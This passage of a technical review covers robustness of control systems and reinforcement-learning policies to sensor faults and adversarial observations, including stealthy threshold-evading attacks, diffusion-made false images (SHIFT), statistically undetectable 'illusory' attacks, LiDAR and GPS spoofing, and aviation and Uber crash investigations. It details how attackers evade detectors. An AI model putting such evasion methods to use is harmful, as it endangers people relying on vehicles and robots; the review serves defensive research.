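| Last quarter missing, filled with the average | 50 of 50 |
| Last quarter missing, filled with the last value | 48 of 50 |

Gupta concludes that the average is a poor choice for prediction but useful for alarms. That conclusion is doubtful because all 50 test runs ended in a disruption. An alarm that always sounded would also score 50 out of 50, and there were no normal runs in which to count false alarms. The alarm also did much better with a quarter of its data missing than with complete data, which is suspicious. The substituted values may have lowered the predicted current enough to set off the alarm. Gupta gives a similar explanation for why randomly missing values sometimes increased the number of disruptions caught.

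The recordings also show that real gaps do not occur independently, although many of the theoretical results assume they do. In a sample of 300 runs, two of the instruments always lost exactly the same share of their data, because a single trigger starts both. When it fires late, neither has readings at the start of the run, so neither can be used to reconstruct the other's missing data.

Sensors that fail independently can replace each other much better. At Alcator C-Mod, an American fusion device, the main sensor for the plasma current failed in the final year of operation. The operators instead used a known physical law to calculate the current from magnetic sensors around the plasma. According to Gupta, the disruption predictor caught as many disruptions as before.

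## Tests against attackers who know the defence

Fog doesn't depend on the software a robot runs, but an adaptive attacker studies the software and then chooses the corruption it handles worst. If a detector catches 99 percent of the false readings in a test set, the attacker can find out what the other 1 percent have in common and send only readings of that kind. Tests on fixed corruptions measure how well a defence works on average, so they can miss the weakness an adaptive attacker would exploit.

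Benchmarks do not always include attackers who know the defence. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library for testing robust reinforcement learning, groups observation attacks with sensor noise, bias and missing feedback, and describes the attacks as bounded.

### What each response exposes

An attacker can get past a detector by staying within its limits. Suppose the robot driving toward the wall, with its 0.3 m gate, predicts each distance from the last accepted reading, and an attacker increases the error by 5 cm with each reading. Every reading passes the gate, and when the robot hits the wall after four seconds, the sensor reading still shows a metre of free space.

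*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) studies attackers who know the system, its Kalman filter and the detector's threshold. They can avoid an alarm by keeping every reading just inside the threshold, but this limits what they can do. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) uses that limit in a monitor that calculates whether an attack small enough to escape the detector could bring an industrial plant into an unsafe state, and gives a warning if so. The monitor requires a good model of the plant.

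Designers cannot measure a detector's miss rate in advance. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) treats the false-alarm rate as known, because engineers can estimate it from clean data. The miss rate depends on the attack, and an adaptive attacker chooses one that the detector often misses. Down-weighting suspect observations has the same problem, because the weights come from a similar estimate of reliability.

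Reconstruction has a different weakness, which is that a reconstructor turns a strange input into a plausible one, so an attacker only has to make the plausible result wrong. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, study models in which an encoder compresses an image into a list of numbers and a predictor uses them to work out what happens next. A small change to the image can make the encoder output the numbers for a different scene. They proved that if two states can produce the same numbers but an action has different results in them, no predictor can be right about both, so a better predictor cannot make up for a weak encoder.

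### False images that show a different scene

Most of the image defences described so far were tested against attacks that change each pixel slightly. According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, these defences looked strong because such attacks hardly alter what an image shows. In its driving example, pixel changes of up to 15/255 make a street scene visibly noisy but don't move the pedestrians. Sun and Zheng, who had developed one of these defences, wrote the paper with two colleagues. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to produce a clean image of a different scene.

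A false image should first of all be realistic, meaning close to one that the environment could really produce. The paper then defines three further properties:

- **Changed meaning:** the nearest real image is not the true one. For example, a pedestrian is missing.
- **Fit with the history:** the image shows something that could have followed the last few images the agent received.
- **Faithfulness:** the agent's recent observations stay close to the true states.

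The SHIFT paper describes a trilemma in which each existing attack achieves at most two of three properties: changing the meaning of the scene, fitting the agent's history, and being faithful to what has happened. Small pixel changes fit the history and are faithful, but they don't change the meaning. SHIFT-O alters the true scene, for instance by removing a pedestrian from a crossing, but this fits the history imperfectly because pedestrians do not suddenly vanish. SHIFT-I shows an invented run in which the car has already passed the crossing, which is consistent with what the agent has seen but not faithful to what has happened. The three properties need not always conflict, because an attacker who hides a pedestrian from the moment they step into view contradicts nothing the agent has already seen.

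#### Scores

The attacker in the tests knew the policy and the defence and saw the true state at every step. The table shows average rewards with every frame under attack, first for SHIFT-O and then for SHIFT-I. SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN train the policy to respond steadily to small changes. DP-DQN is the diffusion version of Sun and Zheng's pessimistic method, and DMBP is Yang and Xu's denoiser.

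| Policy | Pong | Freeway | Doom | AirSim (driving) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN, no attack | 21 | 34 | 75 | 40 |
| Ordinary DQN | −21 / −21 | 1 / 12 | −354 / −318 | 10 / 6 |
| SA-DQN | −21 / −21 | 19 / 19 | −375 / −337 | 5 / 4 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21 / −21 | 20 / 20 | −300 / −310 | 5 / 5 |
| CAR-DQN | −21 / −21 | 10 / 15 | −335 / −336 | 1 / 1 |
| DP-DQN | −21 / −21 | 22 / 11 | −116 / −303 | 19 / 5 |
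| DMBP | −14 / −21 | 22 / 19 | −185 / −302 | 21 / 6 |

The same defences did far better against older attacks. In Freeway, DP-DQN scored between 28.5 and 30.8 under seven attacks that changed pixels by up to 1/255 or 15/255. In Pong, a PPO policy protected by DMBP scored 20.8 under a pixel attack, −12.3 under SHIFT-O and −20.0 under SHIFT-I. These results support the claim that the older attacks were too weak to test the defences properly.

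The two diffusion defences held up best against SHIFT-O, especially when it altered only a quarter of the frames. DMBP then scored 31 in Freeway and 65 in Doom, although it still lost in Pong. It reconstructs each frame with the help of the last four observations, and most of those were true. (Doom is weak evidence, because even the ordinary policy scored 55 there.)

SHIFT-I removed this advantage by making the history false as well. Against it, the diffusion defences did no better than the steadier policies in Freeway, and DP-DQN did much worse. Limiting SHIFT-I to a quarter of the frames hardly helped, because between attacks it keeps showing the agent frames from the invented run, so the agent never gets a true one.

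No defence scored more than 20.8 in Freeway under SHIFT-I, which is no better than the 21.6 an agent earned earlier by always moving forward. The theory of worst-case attacks predicts this for policies without memory. DMBP has a memory, but SHIFT-I controls what goes into it.

#### Detection

Two detectors that measured changes between frames flagged neither version of SHIFT. These were weak tests, since both detectors also missed a one-degree rotation of the whole image. A third detector, DIRE, is designed to detect images made by diffusion models. It flagged 98 percent of ordinary diffusion images in Pong and 95 percent in Freeway, but only 3 to 5 percent of SHIFT's. The SHIFT paper suggests that steering the images towards harmful actions makes them less like typical diffusion output. A detector trained on SHIFT's own images might do better, but the paper did not test one.

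On Freeway, SHIFT's images also scored lowest on a measure of unrealism, at about 1.0 compared with 3.5 to 15.3 for the other attacks. SHIFT refines its images using the same kind of measure, which explains part of this advantage.

The attacker needs a lot of access, since it has to see the true scene and replace whole frames before they reach the policy. SHIFT also took about 0.2 seconds per frame on one graphics card, which is too slow for a game that needs 15 decisions per second, though faster hardware could fix this.

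### False histories that no test can flag

SHIFT's definition of fit with the history is lenient, because it accepts any next frame that is possible, however unlikely. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, use a stricter, statistical definition. Let h be everything the agent has observed and done during an episode, and let P(h) be the probability of that history without an attack and Q(h) its probability with one. An attack is ε-illusory if it does as much harm as possible while keeping

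KL(P‖Q) = Σₕ P(h) · log(P(h)/Q(h)) ≤ ε.

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two distributions are identical. An attack with zero divergence is a perfect illusory attack.

No test on the history can detect a perfect attack, which leaves every history exactly as likely as it would be without the attack. A test sounds an alarm for some histories and not for others, so the alarm is also equally likely with and without the attack. A test with a 3 percent false-alarm rate therefore flags exactly 3 percent of attacked episodes. An agent that thought an attack 10 percent likely beforehand should still think so after seeing the history, though it can act cautiously because of that 10 percent.

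The divergence limits how well any test can detect an imperfect attack. If ε = 0.1 (using natural logarithms) and the false alarm rate is 3 percent, no test can flag more than about 17 percent of attacked episodes. Testing over more episodes helps, because the divergence adds up to 1 over ten independent episodes and the limit rises to about 69 percent.

Franzmeyer and colleagues give an example with two starting states, A and B, which occur one-third and two-thirds of the time. The agent sees the state and must choose the matching action. An attacker who always swaps the states makes the agent wrong every time, but the agent then sees A two-thirds of the time, which reveals the attack over many episodes. To stay hidden, a perfect attacker shows B whenever the state is A, and shows A half the time when the state is B. The agent still sees A one-third of the time, but it is now wrong two-thirds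 of the time instead of every time.

#### Results with agents and people

The experiments used two balancing tasks and two simulated robots. The detector scored how unusual each observation was and added up small deviations over time, with its threshold set for a false-alarm rate of about 3 percent per episode. The table shows the agent's reward and, in brackets, the share of episodes the detector flagged. The conventional attack is learned, with no limit on how detectable it can be.

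| Task | No attack | Conventional | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| CartPole | 500 | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |

The detector flagged the perfect attacks about as often as normal episodes, as the theory requires. These attacks relied on symmetry in the starting positions. They showed the agent a mirror image of the true start, followed by a run that obeyed the usual physics. They did severe damage in three tasks but reduced reward in Hopper by only 29 percent.

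The ε-illusory attacks have no such guarantee, because the learning procedure only roughly estimates the divergence. Their low detection rates apply to this detector, and another might detect more of them. In HalfCheetah, the complete lack of alarms is itself a sign of an attack, because a detector with a 3 percent false-alarm rate would raise no alarms in 100 normal episodes only about 5 percent of the time. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* describes "hidden" attacks that avoid this by setting off alarms at the normal rate.

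Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed short clips of the two balancing tasks to ten university students, who marked the clips that seemed to show a different system from the one in an introductory video. They marked 34 percent of the normal clips, 32 percent of those with an ε-illusory attack, and more than 80 percent of those with conventional attacks. With only ten participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference between normal and illusory clips.

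A reconstruction based on the same history gives no protection here, because a perfect attack produces the observations that a good predictor expects. The proof assumes that the attacker controls everything the agent observes and that the agent receives no reward signal while in use. A single uncorrupted reading from another source can reveal the attack.

### Provoking rejection

In their combined score for harm and detectability, Franzmeyer and colleagues counted an attack as harmless in every episode that the detector flagged. This assumes that responding to an alarm does the agent no harm. An attacker can exploit that response without a believable forgery, because obvious nonsense will trigger the alarm. If the robot stops at every alarm, the attacker can stop it. If it holds the last value instead, the attacker can leave it with a stale observation.

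Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, tested an attack of this kind on LiDAR, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser pulses. By default, the LiDARs they examined keep only the strongest echo in each direction, and the driving software then discards echoes from implausibly close to the sensor. An attacker can therefore create false echoes in that zone that are stronger than the real echoes from a pedestrian. The sensor keeps the false echoes and the software then discards them, which leaves neither the pedestrian nor the false echoes in the data.

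In tests on three models that combine LiDAR with a camera, the attack reduced the obstacle detection rate by 43 to 76 percent. With a real car moving at 5 km/h, it removed 90 percent of an obstacle's points in 92.7 percent of attempts. The problem arises partly because the software treats the gap as empty space. Cao and colleagues tested two checks for such gaps. One looks for false shadows and caught 91.2 percent of attacks, with 17.5 percent false alarms. The other uses the horizontal angles of the echoes and caught all attacks, with 0.02 percent false alarms. Such an alarm identifies the direction in which the car is blind, but not what is there.

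An attacker can also falsify one sensor's readings so that the filter rejects another sensor's correct ones. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) studied the software that Baidu's Apollo self-driving system uses to locate a car. It combines satellite positions (GPS), LiDAR positions and motion-sensor readings in a Kalman filter, with a gate that rejects outliers. In 76 percent of ten-second periods from a real drive, even the most damaging false GPS positions could not move the estimate by the 0.9 m needed to take the car off a local road. But in 14 percent of the periods, the error exceeded 2 m. The filter's uncertainty was already high at those times, so it gave the false positions more weight. Its estimate moved so far that the correct LiDAR positions fell outside the gate, and the filter began to reject them.

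Here the attacker deliberately causes the lock-out described earlier. Across six recorded drives, an attack that waited for such moments took the car off the road in at least 97 percent of cases and moved it into the wrong lane in 91.3 percent, using the best settings and attacks of up to two minutes. With settings chosen by a practical method, the averages were 84.2 and 80.7 percent. The false GPS positions had to be believable enough to pass the gate, so this attack combines forgery with forced rejection.

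How long the damage lasts depends on the system. *Towards a formal notion of impact metric for cyber-physical attacks (full version)* (2018) analyses an attack that sends a controller false intrusion signals for a limited time, and finds that the system recovers as soon as the signals stop. A filter that has begun rejecting readings from its uncorrupted sensor may never recover.

Both measurements concern hand-written filtering rules. Few studies seem to have measured forced rejection against a learned policy's detector. The nearest evidence comes from Zhuang and colleagues' tests, where pausing at missing observations harmed robot-arm policies. Those observations went missing at random, but an attacker could choose the worst moments.

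### Training against the attacker

One defence is to train the policy against an attacker that is also learning. This assumes that attacks in use will resemble those in training, and the evidence for large attacks is not encouraging. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested ATLA, a method of this kind, and randomised smoothing, which adds noise to observations so that small changes matter less. Against small perturbations, smoothing improved performance under attack by an average of 61 percent and ATLA by 10 percent. When the perturbations were four times as large, the gains fell to 15 percent for smoothing and 8 percent for ATLA.

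When a policy is retrained, the attacker can also retrain, as the retrained message attacker showed. Two newer methods, PROTECTED and GRAD, prepare for a wider range of attackers. PROTECTED trains a set of policies and switches between them in use, while GRAD treats training as a game against attacks that are linked over time. According to the SHIFT paper, both take more than 20 hours to train even on fairly simple simulated robots, so its tests on images left them out. It is still unknown how well a policy trained against SHIFT would resist it.

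Rathbun and colleagues apply adversarial training to the encoder instead, and report significant improvements in four families of world models. Their theory assumes that the attacker never changes which state an image shows. It assigns every possible image to the nearest real one, so a perturbed image is certain to keep its original assignment only if the perturbation is smaller than half the distance between the two closest real images. SHIFT deliberately produces images that belong to a different state, so this kind of robustness does not cover it.

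### Majorities of honest sources

Guarantees based on the number of corrupted sources hold whatever the attacker sends, even if the attacker knows the method. Two examples are AME's guarantee for messages and the limit on how many false sensors an estimator can correct. Both assume that the attacker controls less than a certain share of the sources (always less than half) and that the honest sources have enough information in common.

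The number of sensors can overstate the protection they give, though. Ten LiDARs of the same model share the same flaws, and if their data pass through one compromised computer, an attacker there can alter all of it. A robot whose only sensor is one camera cannot use a defence that relies on most sensors being correct.

### Independent sensors and authenticated channels

Even one additional source of information can help if the attacker cannot reach it. The SHIFT paper notes that an agent can detect SHIFT-I if it sees a single true state before the harm is done. The robot heading for the wall could do this by comparing its range finder's readings with the distance its wheels have covered, unless the attacker has tampered with both.

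*Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) uses a second LiDAR and assumes that the attacker's equipment can reach only one of the two. The second LiDAR's usefulness depends on whether it sees all of the affected area, part of it or none. Such checks also assume that sensors that are not under attack rarely disagree. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) challenges that assumption by using ordinary mirrors, which can add or remove objects in LiDAR data without any electronics. If shop windows often cause similar disagreements, a strict check will produce many false alarms.

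Combining data from several sensors is not enough; the system also has to check the sensors against each other. Apollo's filter had an unattacked LiDAR to compare with the false GPS, and the models in Cao and colleagues' tests had a working camera. Both attacks still succeeded, because the software had no rule for a lasting conflict between two sensors.

Authentication protects the channel through which observations arrive. A digital signature proves that a message came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has altered it since, but a robot under an attacker's control can still sign false messages with its own key. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) develops a physical form of authentication for sensors that send out their own pulses. For example, if a sensor skips a pulse at random and still receives an echo,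 the echo must be false. This works only if the attacker cannot predict or detect the skipped pulse in time.

Some newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses and give them a recognisable pattern, which makes false echoes harder to insert. However, *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, describes an attack that removes objects from these sensors' data without matching their timing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes more generally that blocking a signal may be easier than forging a valid, authenticated message. An attacker who can no longer forge readings may therefore still be able to remove them, so the policy needs to be trained with long gaps as well as false readings.

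## Accident investigations: what rejection rules did in service

The best-documented failures of rejection in service come from aircraft with hand-written rules. Investigators could compare each step of these rules with flight recordings, so their reports describe in detail what rejecting or holding an input does in a working control loop. None of these aircraft used a learned policy, so the reports cannot show how often learned policies fail in the same way. A fatal crash involving a self-driving test car is more relevant to learned policies, because such cars usually recognise objects with trained networks, but the rules that failed in that crash were also written by engineers.

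### A spike at the end of a hold

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose suddenly dropped. Almost everyone without a seat belt hit the ceiling. The accident injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, including nine of the crew, and 12 people had serious injuries.

The report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the dive to false readings of the angle of attack, which is roughly the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wings. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose much of their lift, so the flight computers push the nose down before that happens. Three separate units supply the angle. The computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2, and they handled a suspect reading as follows:

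1. If unit 1 or unit 2 differed too much from the median of the three, the computer held its last accepted value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the difference lasted for more than one second, the computer rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. After the hold, it used the average of the other two.
3. If the difference disappeared sooner, the computer went back to units 1 and 2 when the hold ended, and treated their first readings as valid.

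This rule handled most faults. A single short spike caused only a brief hold, and a unit that stayed wrong lost its influence. But unit 1 began to produce repeated spikes, and two minutes later one of those spikes was present when a hold ended. The table is based on the ATSB's reconstruction.

| Time since first spike | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle used by the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | about 2.3° | about 2.3° | 2.3° |
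| 0 to 1.2 s | spike, then normal | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° (second spike) | 2.3° | 26° |
| After about 1.6 s | normal | 2.3° | falling gradually from 26° |

At 26 degrees, two protective functions together moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that tilt the nose up or down, by 10 degrees. The second spike continued for only about 0.4 seconds after the hold, but the functions stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's control stick had no effect. The extra 1.4 seconds came from a limit on how fast the computer's value could change. Such a limit normally softens the effect of a sudden bad reading, but here the first reading after the hold bypassed the limit, which then slowed the return to the correct value.

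The held value did no harm, because the true angle hardly changed in 1.2 seconds. The weakness was that the hold ended without rechecking the readings, like a gate that reopens after a fixed number of rejections. Units 2 and 3 were working normally, so comparing all three readings again before ending the hold would have exposed the spike.

The odds that a second spike is present when the 1.2-second hold ends depend on how faults arrive. This is practically impossible if spikes come singly and weeks apart, but if a faulty unit spends 1 percent of its time in randomly timed spikes, about one hold in a hundred will end during one. The ATSB found that the system's design and testing had not fully accounted for frequent spikes from one unit. The unit had probably labeled the value of one quantity as another and sent it as valid data. The investigators could not establish what triggered this.

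#### Backup computers with the same rule

Each flight computer calculates its commands in two channels that check each other. During the dive, the channels read the sensors at slightly different times and calculated different commands, so the computer reported a fault and another one took over the elevators. This backup protected the aircraft against a broken computer, but the second computer used the same rule for the angle of attack and so had the same flaw. Less than three minutes after the first dive, at least four more spikes led to a second, smaller dive.

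Limits on the protective functions kept the flaw from being more dangerous. Below 500 feet, the stall protection had a two-second delay. The computer would have rejected the unit after a spike that long, so the two-spike sequence could not trigger a dive at that height. The other function worked only above Mach 0.65 (65 percent of the speed of sound), much faster than an aircraft flies just before landing. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing. Designers can similarly limit how far one reading can change a learned policy's action when a mistake would do the most harm.

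The ATSB knew of no other dive from this cause in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and the related A340s. That rate was within the certification limits for a failure with "hazardous" but not "catastrophic" effects. Airbus still redesigned the rule so that incorrect data from any one unit could not affect it (ATSB, 2011).

### Two frozen sensors and one working one

Airbus had recognised another weakness when it developed the A330, and the redesign did not address it. If two units give similar wrong readings, comparing the three rejects the correct one. According to the ATSB, Airbus considered such a double failure "extremely improbable". Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, two angle-of-attack sensors failed together on an Airbus A320, which used a different rejection rule.

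#### XL Airways Germany Flight 888T

The A320 took off from Perpignan in southern France on 27 November 2008 for a systems check before its return to Air New Zealand, which had leased it out. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reports in *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving at 32,000 feet and remained stuck for the rest of the flight. When the crew later tested the stall protection, they lost control and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

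Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering its sensors. *Hands across the sea*, by two BEA investigators (David and Sartorius, 2011), describes a test in which a jet of water got into the housing of such a sensor. Even a small amount of water, once frozen, blocked the sensor. *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016), which quotes the BEA's final report at length, gives the stuck readings as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Both were normal for cruise, and they were so similar that the monitoring system gave the crew no warning.

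For the test, the crew slowed the aircraft and waited for the protection to activate. The real angle of attack rose, but the two frozen sensors still reported the cruise angle, so the protection did not activate. At 99 knots and 2,910 feet, a separate stall warning sounded at about the right angle, which the BEA took as evidence that sensor 3 was working. The aircraft therefore had a good reading that could trigger the warning, but that reading did not activate the protection.

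The frozen sensors were only part of the cause. Airbus's programme for such tests called for an altitude of 14,000 feet, and the crew had no special training for these tests. The captain responded to the stall warning by adding power and lowering the nose, but the automatic trim had already moved the tail's horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up. The flight control system then switched to a simpler mode without automatic trim, and nobody adjusted the stabiliser by hand. Full power pushed the nose up further, to 57 degrees. The recordings ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

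The crew had also been shown a clue that did not depend on comparing the sensors. One system on the aircraft estimated its weight from the angle of attack, and another from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The frozen sensors made these estimates differ, and a message to check the weight appeared, but the crew did not notice it. Even if they had, they would still have had to work out the cause, because the message did not mention the sensors.

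#### An outvoted sensor near Pamplona

In a later incident, the vote itself went wrong. On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing after take-off from Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at about 4.5 degrees. According to the interim report of Germany's air accident bureau, BFU (2015), the flight computers compare each sensor with the mean of all three and reject one that is too far from that mean. They use only sensors 1 and 2 for their other calculations, provided neither has been rejected.

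Suppose both frozen sensors read 4.5 degrees and the true angle is 1.5 degrees. The mean is 3.5, so the working sensor is 2 degrees from it and each frozen sensor is only 1 degree from it. Whatever the true angle is, the working sensor is twice as far from the mean as the others, so it is always the first to cross the threshold.

On this flight, the dive began before the vote had rejected anything:

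1. The stall protection acts above a certain angle, which falls as the aircraft flies faster. By 8:03, it had fallen to 4.2 degrees, which was below the frozen readings.
2. The co-pilot switched off the autopilot, and the protection immediately pushed the nose down. He pulled the stick back as far as three-quarters of its range, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute.
3. About a minute after the dive began, the computers rejected sensor 3, the only one still working.
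4. The commander pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet. He then had to keep it more than halfway back to stay level.

The computers were already relying on the two frozen sensors when they rejected the good one, so the rejection did not cause the dive. But it reinforced the error by excluding the only reading that contradicted it.

The crew first switched off the unit connected to sensor 3, which changed nothing. Technicians on the ground had received the three readings by data link and suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. Nearly an hour after the dive began, the crew switched off unit 2, which put the aircraft into a mode without the stall protection. The autopilot worked again, and the flight landed safely.

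The same fault had opposite effects on the two flights. Near Perpignan, the frozen angle was too low for a slow aircraft close to a stall, and the protection failed to activate. Near Pamplona, it was too high for a fast aircraft flying normally, and the protection activated unnecessarily. A fixed substitute value cannot be safe in both situations, even if it was accurate when the sensor froze.

A month after the Pamplona incident, Airbus told crews facing this problem to switch off two of the three units, and Europe's aviation regulator made the procedure compulsory the next day. The procedure deliberately disables the protection, so the pilots must avoid a stall themselves. An unmanned machine would need another controller that could take over without the rejected sensors. In an airworthiness directive, the US Department of Transportation also requires A320-family aircraft to have software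 that better detects blocked sensors, including several at once. One possible sign of a blocked sensor is a reading that stays constant while the aircraft climbs, turns and changes speed, which comparing the sensors at a single moment cannot reveal.

### A pedestrian whose history disappeared

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The automated system was in control, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and lit by street lamps.

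According to Smart Cities Dive, which reported the board's findings, the system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before it. In between, it changed its classification of her several times. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that this mattered because the system treated her as a new object with no history after each change. Whenever it classified her as unknown, it also assumed that she was not moving.

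A tracking system calculates an object's speed and direction from its successive positions. With only one position, it cannot determine whether someone is standing at the roadside or walking into the car's path. A person walking at 1.4 m per second covers about 6 m in the 4.4 seconds between detection and recognition, which is easily enough to measure. The changing labels were a reason to doubt what the object was, but not where it had been. By discarding the positions along with the label, the system lost good observations.

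A recurrent policy could lose information in the same way if a safeguard reset its memory whenever two inputs seemed inconsistent. The reset would delete everything the policy had inferred from earlier readings. Rejecting only the doubtful input would preserve those inferences.

#### Waiting to avoid a false alarm

When the system finally recognised the danger, another safeguard delayed its response. Uber's engineers had added "action suppression" to prevent unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Emergencies are rare, so even a good detector's alarms can be mostly false, as in the earlier base-rate example, and braking hard for no reason can also cause a crash.

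A fixed delay that is harmless early on can remove most of the benefit of braking in the last moments. Suppose a car travelling at 70 km/h can brake at 7 m/s² and is 1.2 seconds from an obstacle at its present speed. If it brakes at once, it hits the obstacle at about 26 km/h. If it waits one second first, it hits at about 65 km/h. With five seconds' warning, it could wait one second and still stop before the obstacle.

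In Tempe, the loss of tracking history removed the early warning, and action suppression then shortened the time left to react. Volvo's own collision-avoidance systems, a possible backup, were also inactive, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. IEEE Spectrum reports that they were inactive because Volvo's radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors.

This crash is the closest of these cases to a learned policy, but hand-written software handled the uncertain classifications, so it is weak evidence of how a network trained to drive from raw sensor data would have reacted.

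### What the accident record leaves out

In each case, the vehicle already had the data needed to expose the error. The Qantas aircraft had two normal units, the A320 had a conflicting weight estimate, the A321 had a working third sensor, and the Uber car had recorded the woman's earlier positions. More sensors might not have helped, because the rules ignored or discarded measurements from the existing ones.

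An accident can also follow when a system correctly rejects a bad input. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The flight control system rejected the unreliable speeds, as designed, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the BEA's final report. The crew then had to fly without reliable speeds. Within four and a half minutes, the aircraft had fallen into the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

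Successful rejections rarely lead to an investigation. Suppose one fleet has 10,000 sensor faults, another has ten, and each fleet's rejection rule fails once. Each fleet produces one accident report, although the second rule is a thousand times more likely to fail when a fault occurs. To compare the rules, an investigator would need to know about the faults that caused no harm.

The ATSB's report on Qantas Flight 72 contains a small part of this missing record. In more than 128 million hours of unit operation, the investigators found three flights on which a unit of the same model had produced such spikes. Besides Flight 72, there was one in 2006, on the same aircraft and with the same unit, and one in December 2008, on a different A330. Neither of these two flights ended in a dive. Three flights are too few for a failure rate, but they show that the rule's apparent reliability depends on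 what one counts. It failed once in 28 million flight hours, or on one of the three flights known to have had this fault.

The BFU met the same difficulty after the Pamplona incident. It received several analyses of how often angle-of-attack sensors had frozen on other flights, based on data airlines had collected. The analyses used different methods, and the bureau did not fully know how each was done. At the time of its interim report, it was still trying to estimate how likely a similar incident was.
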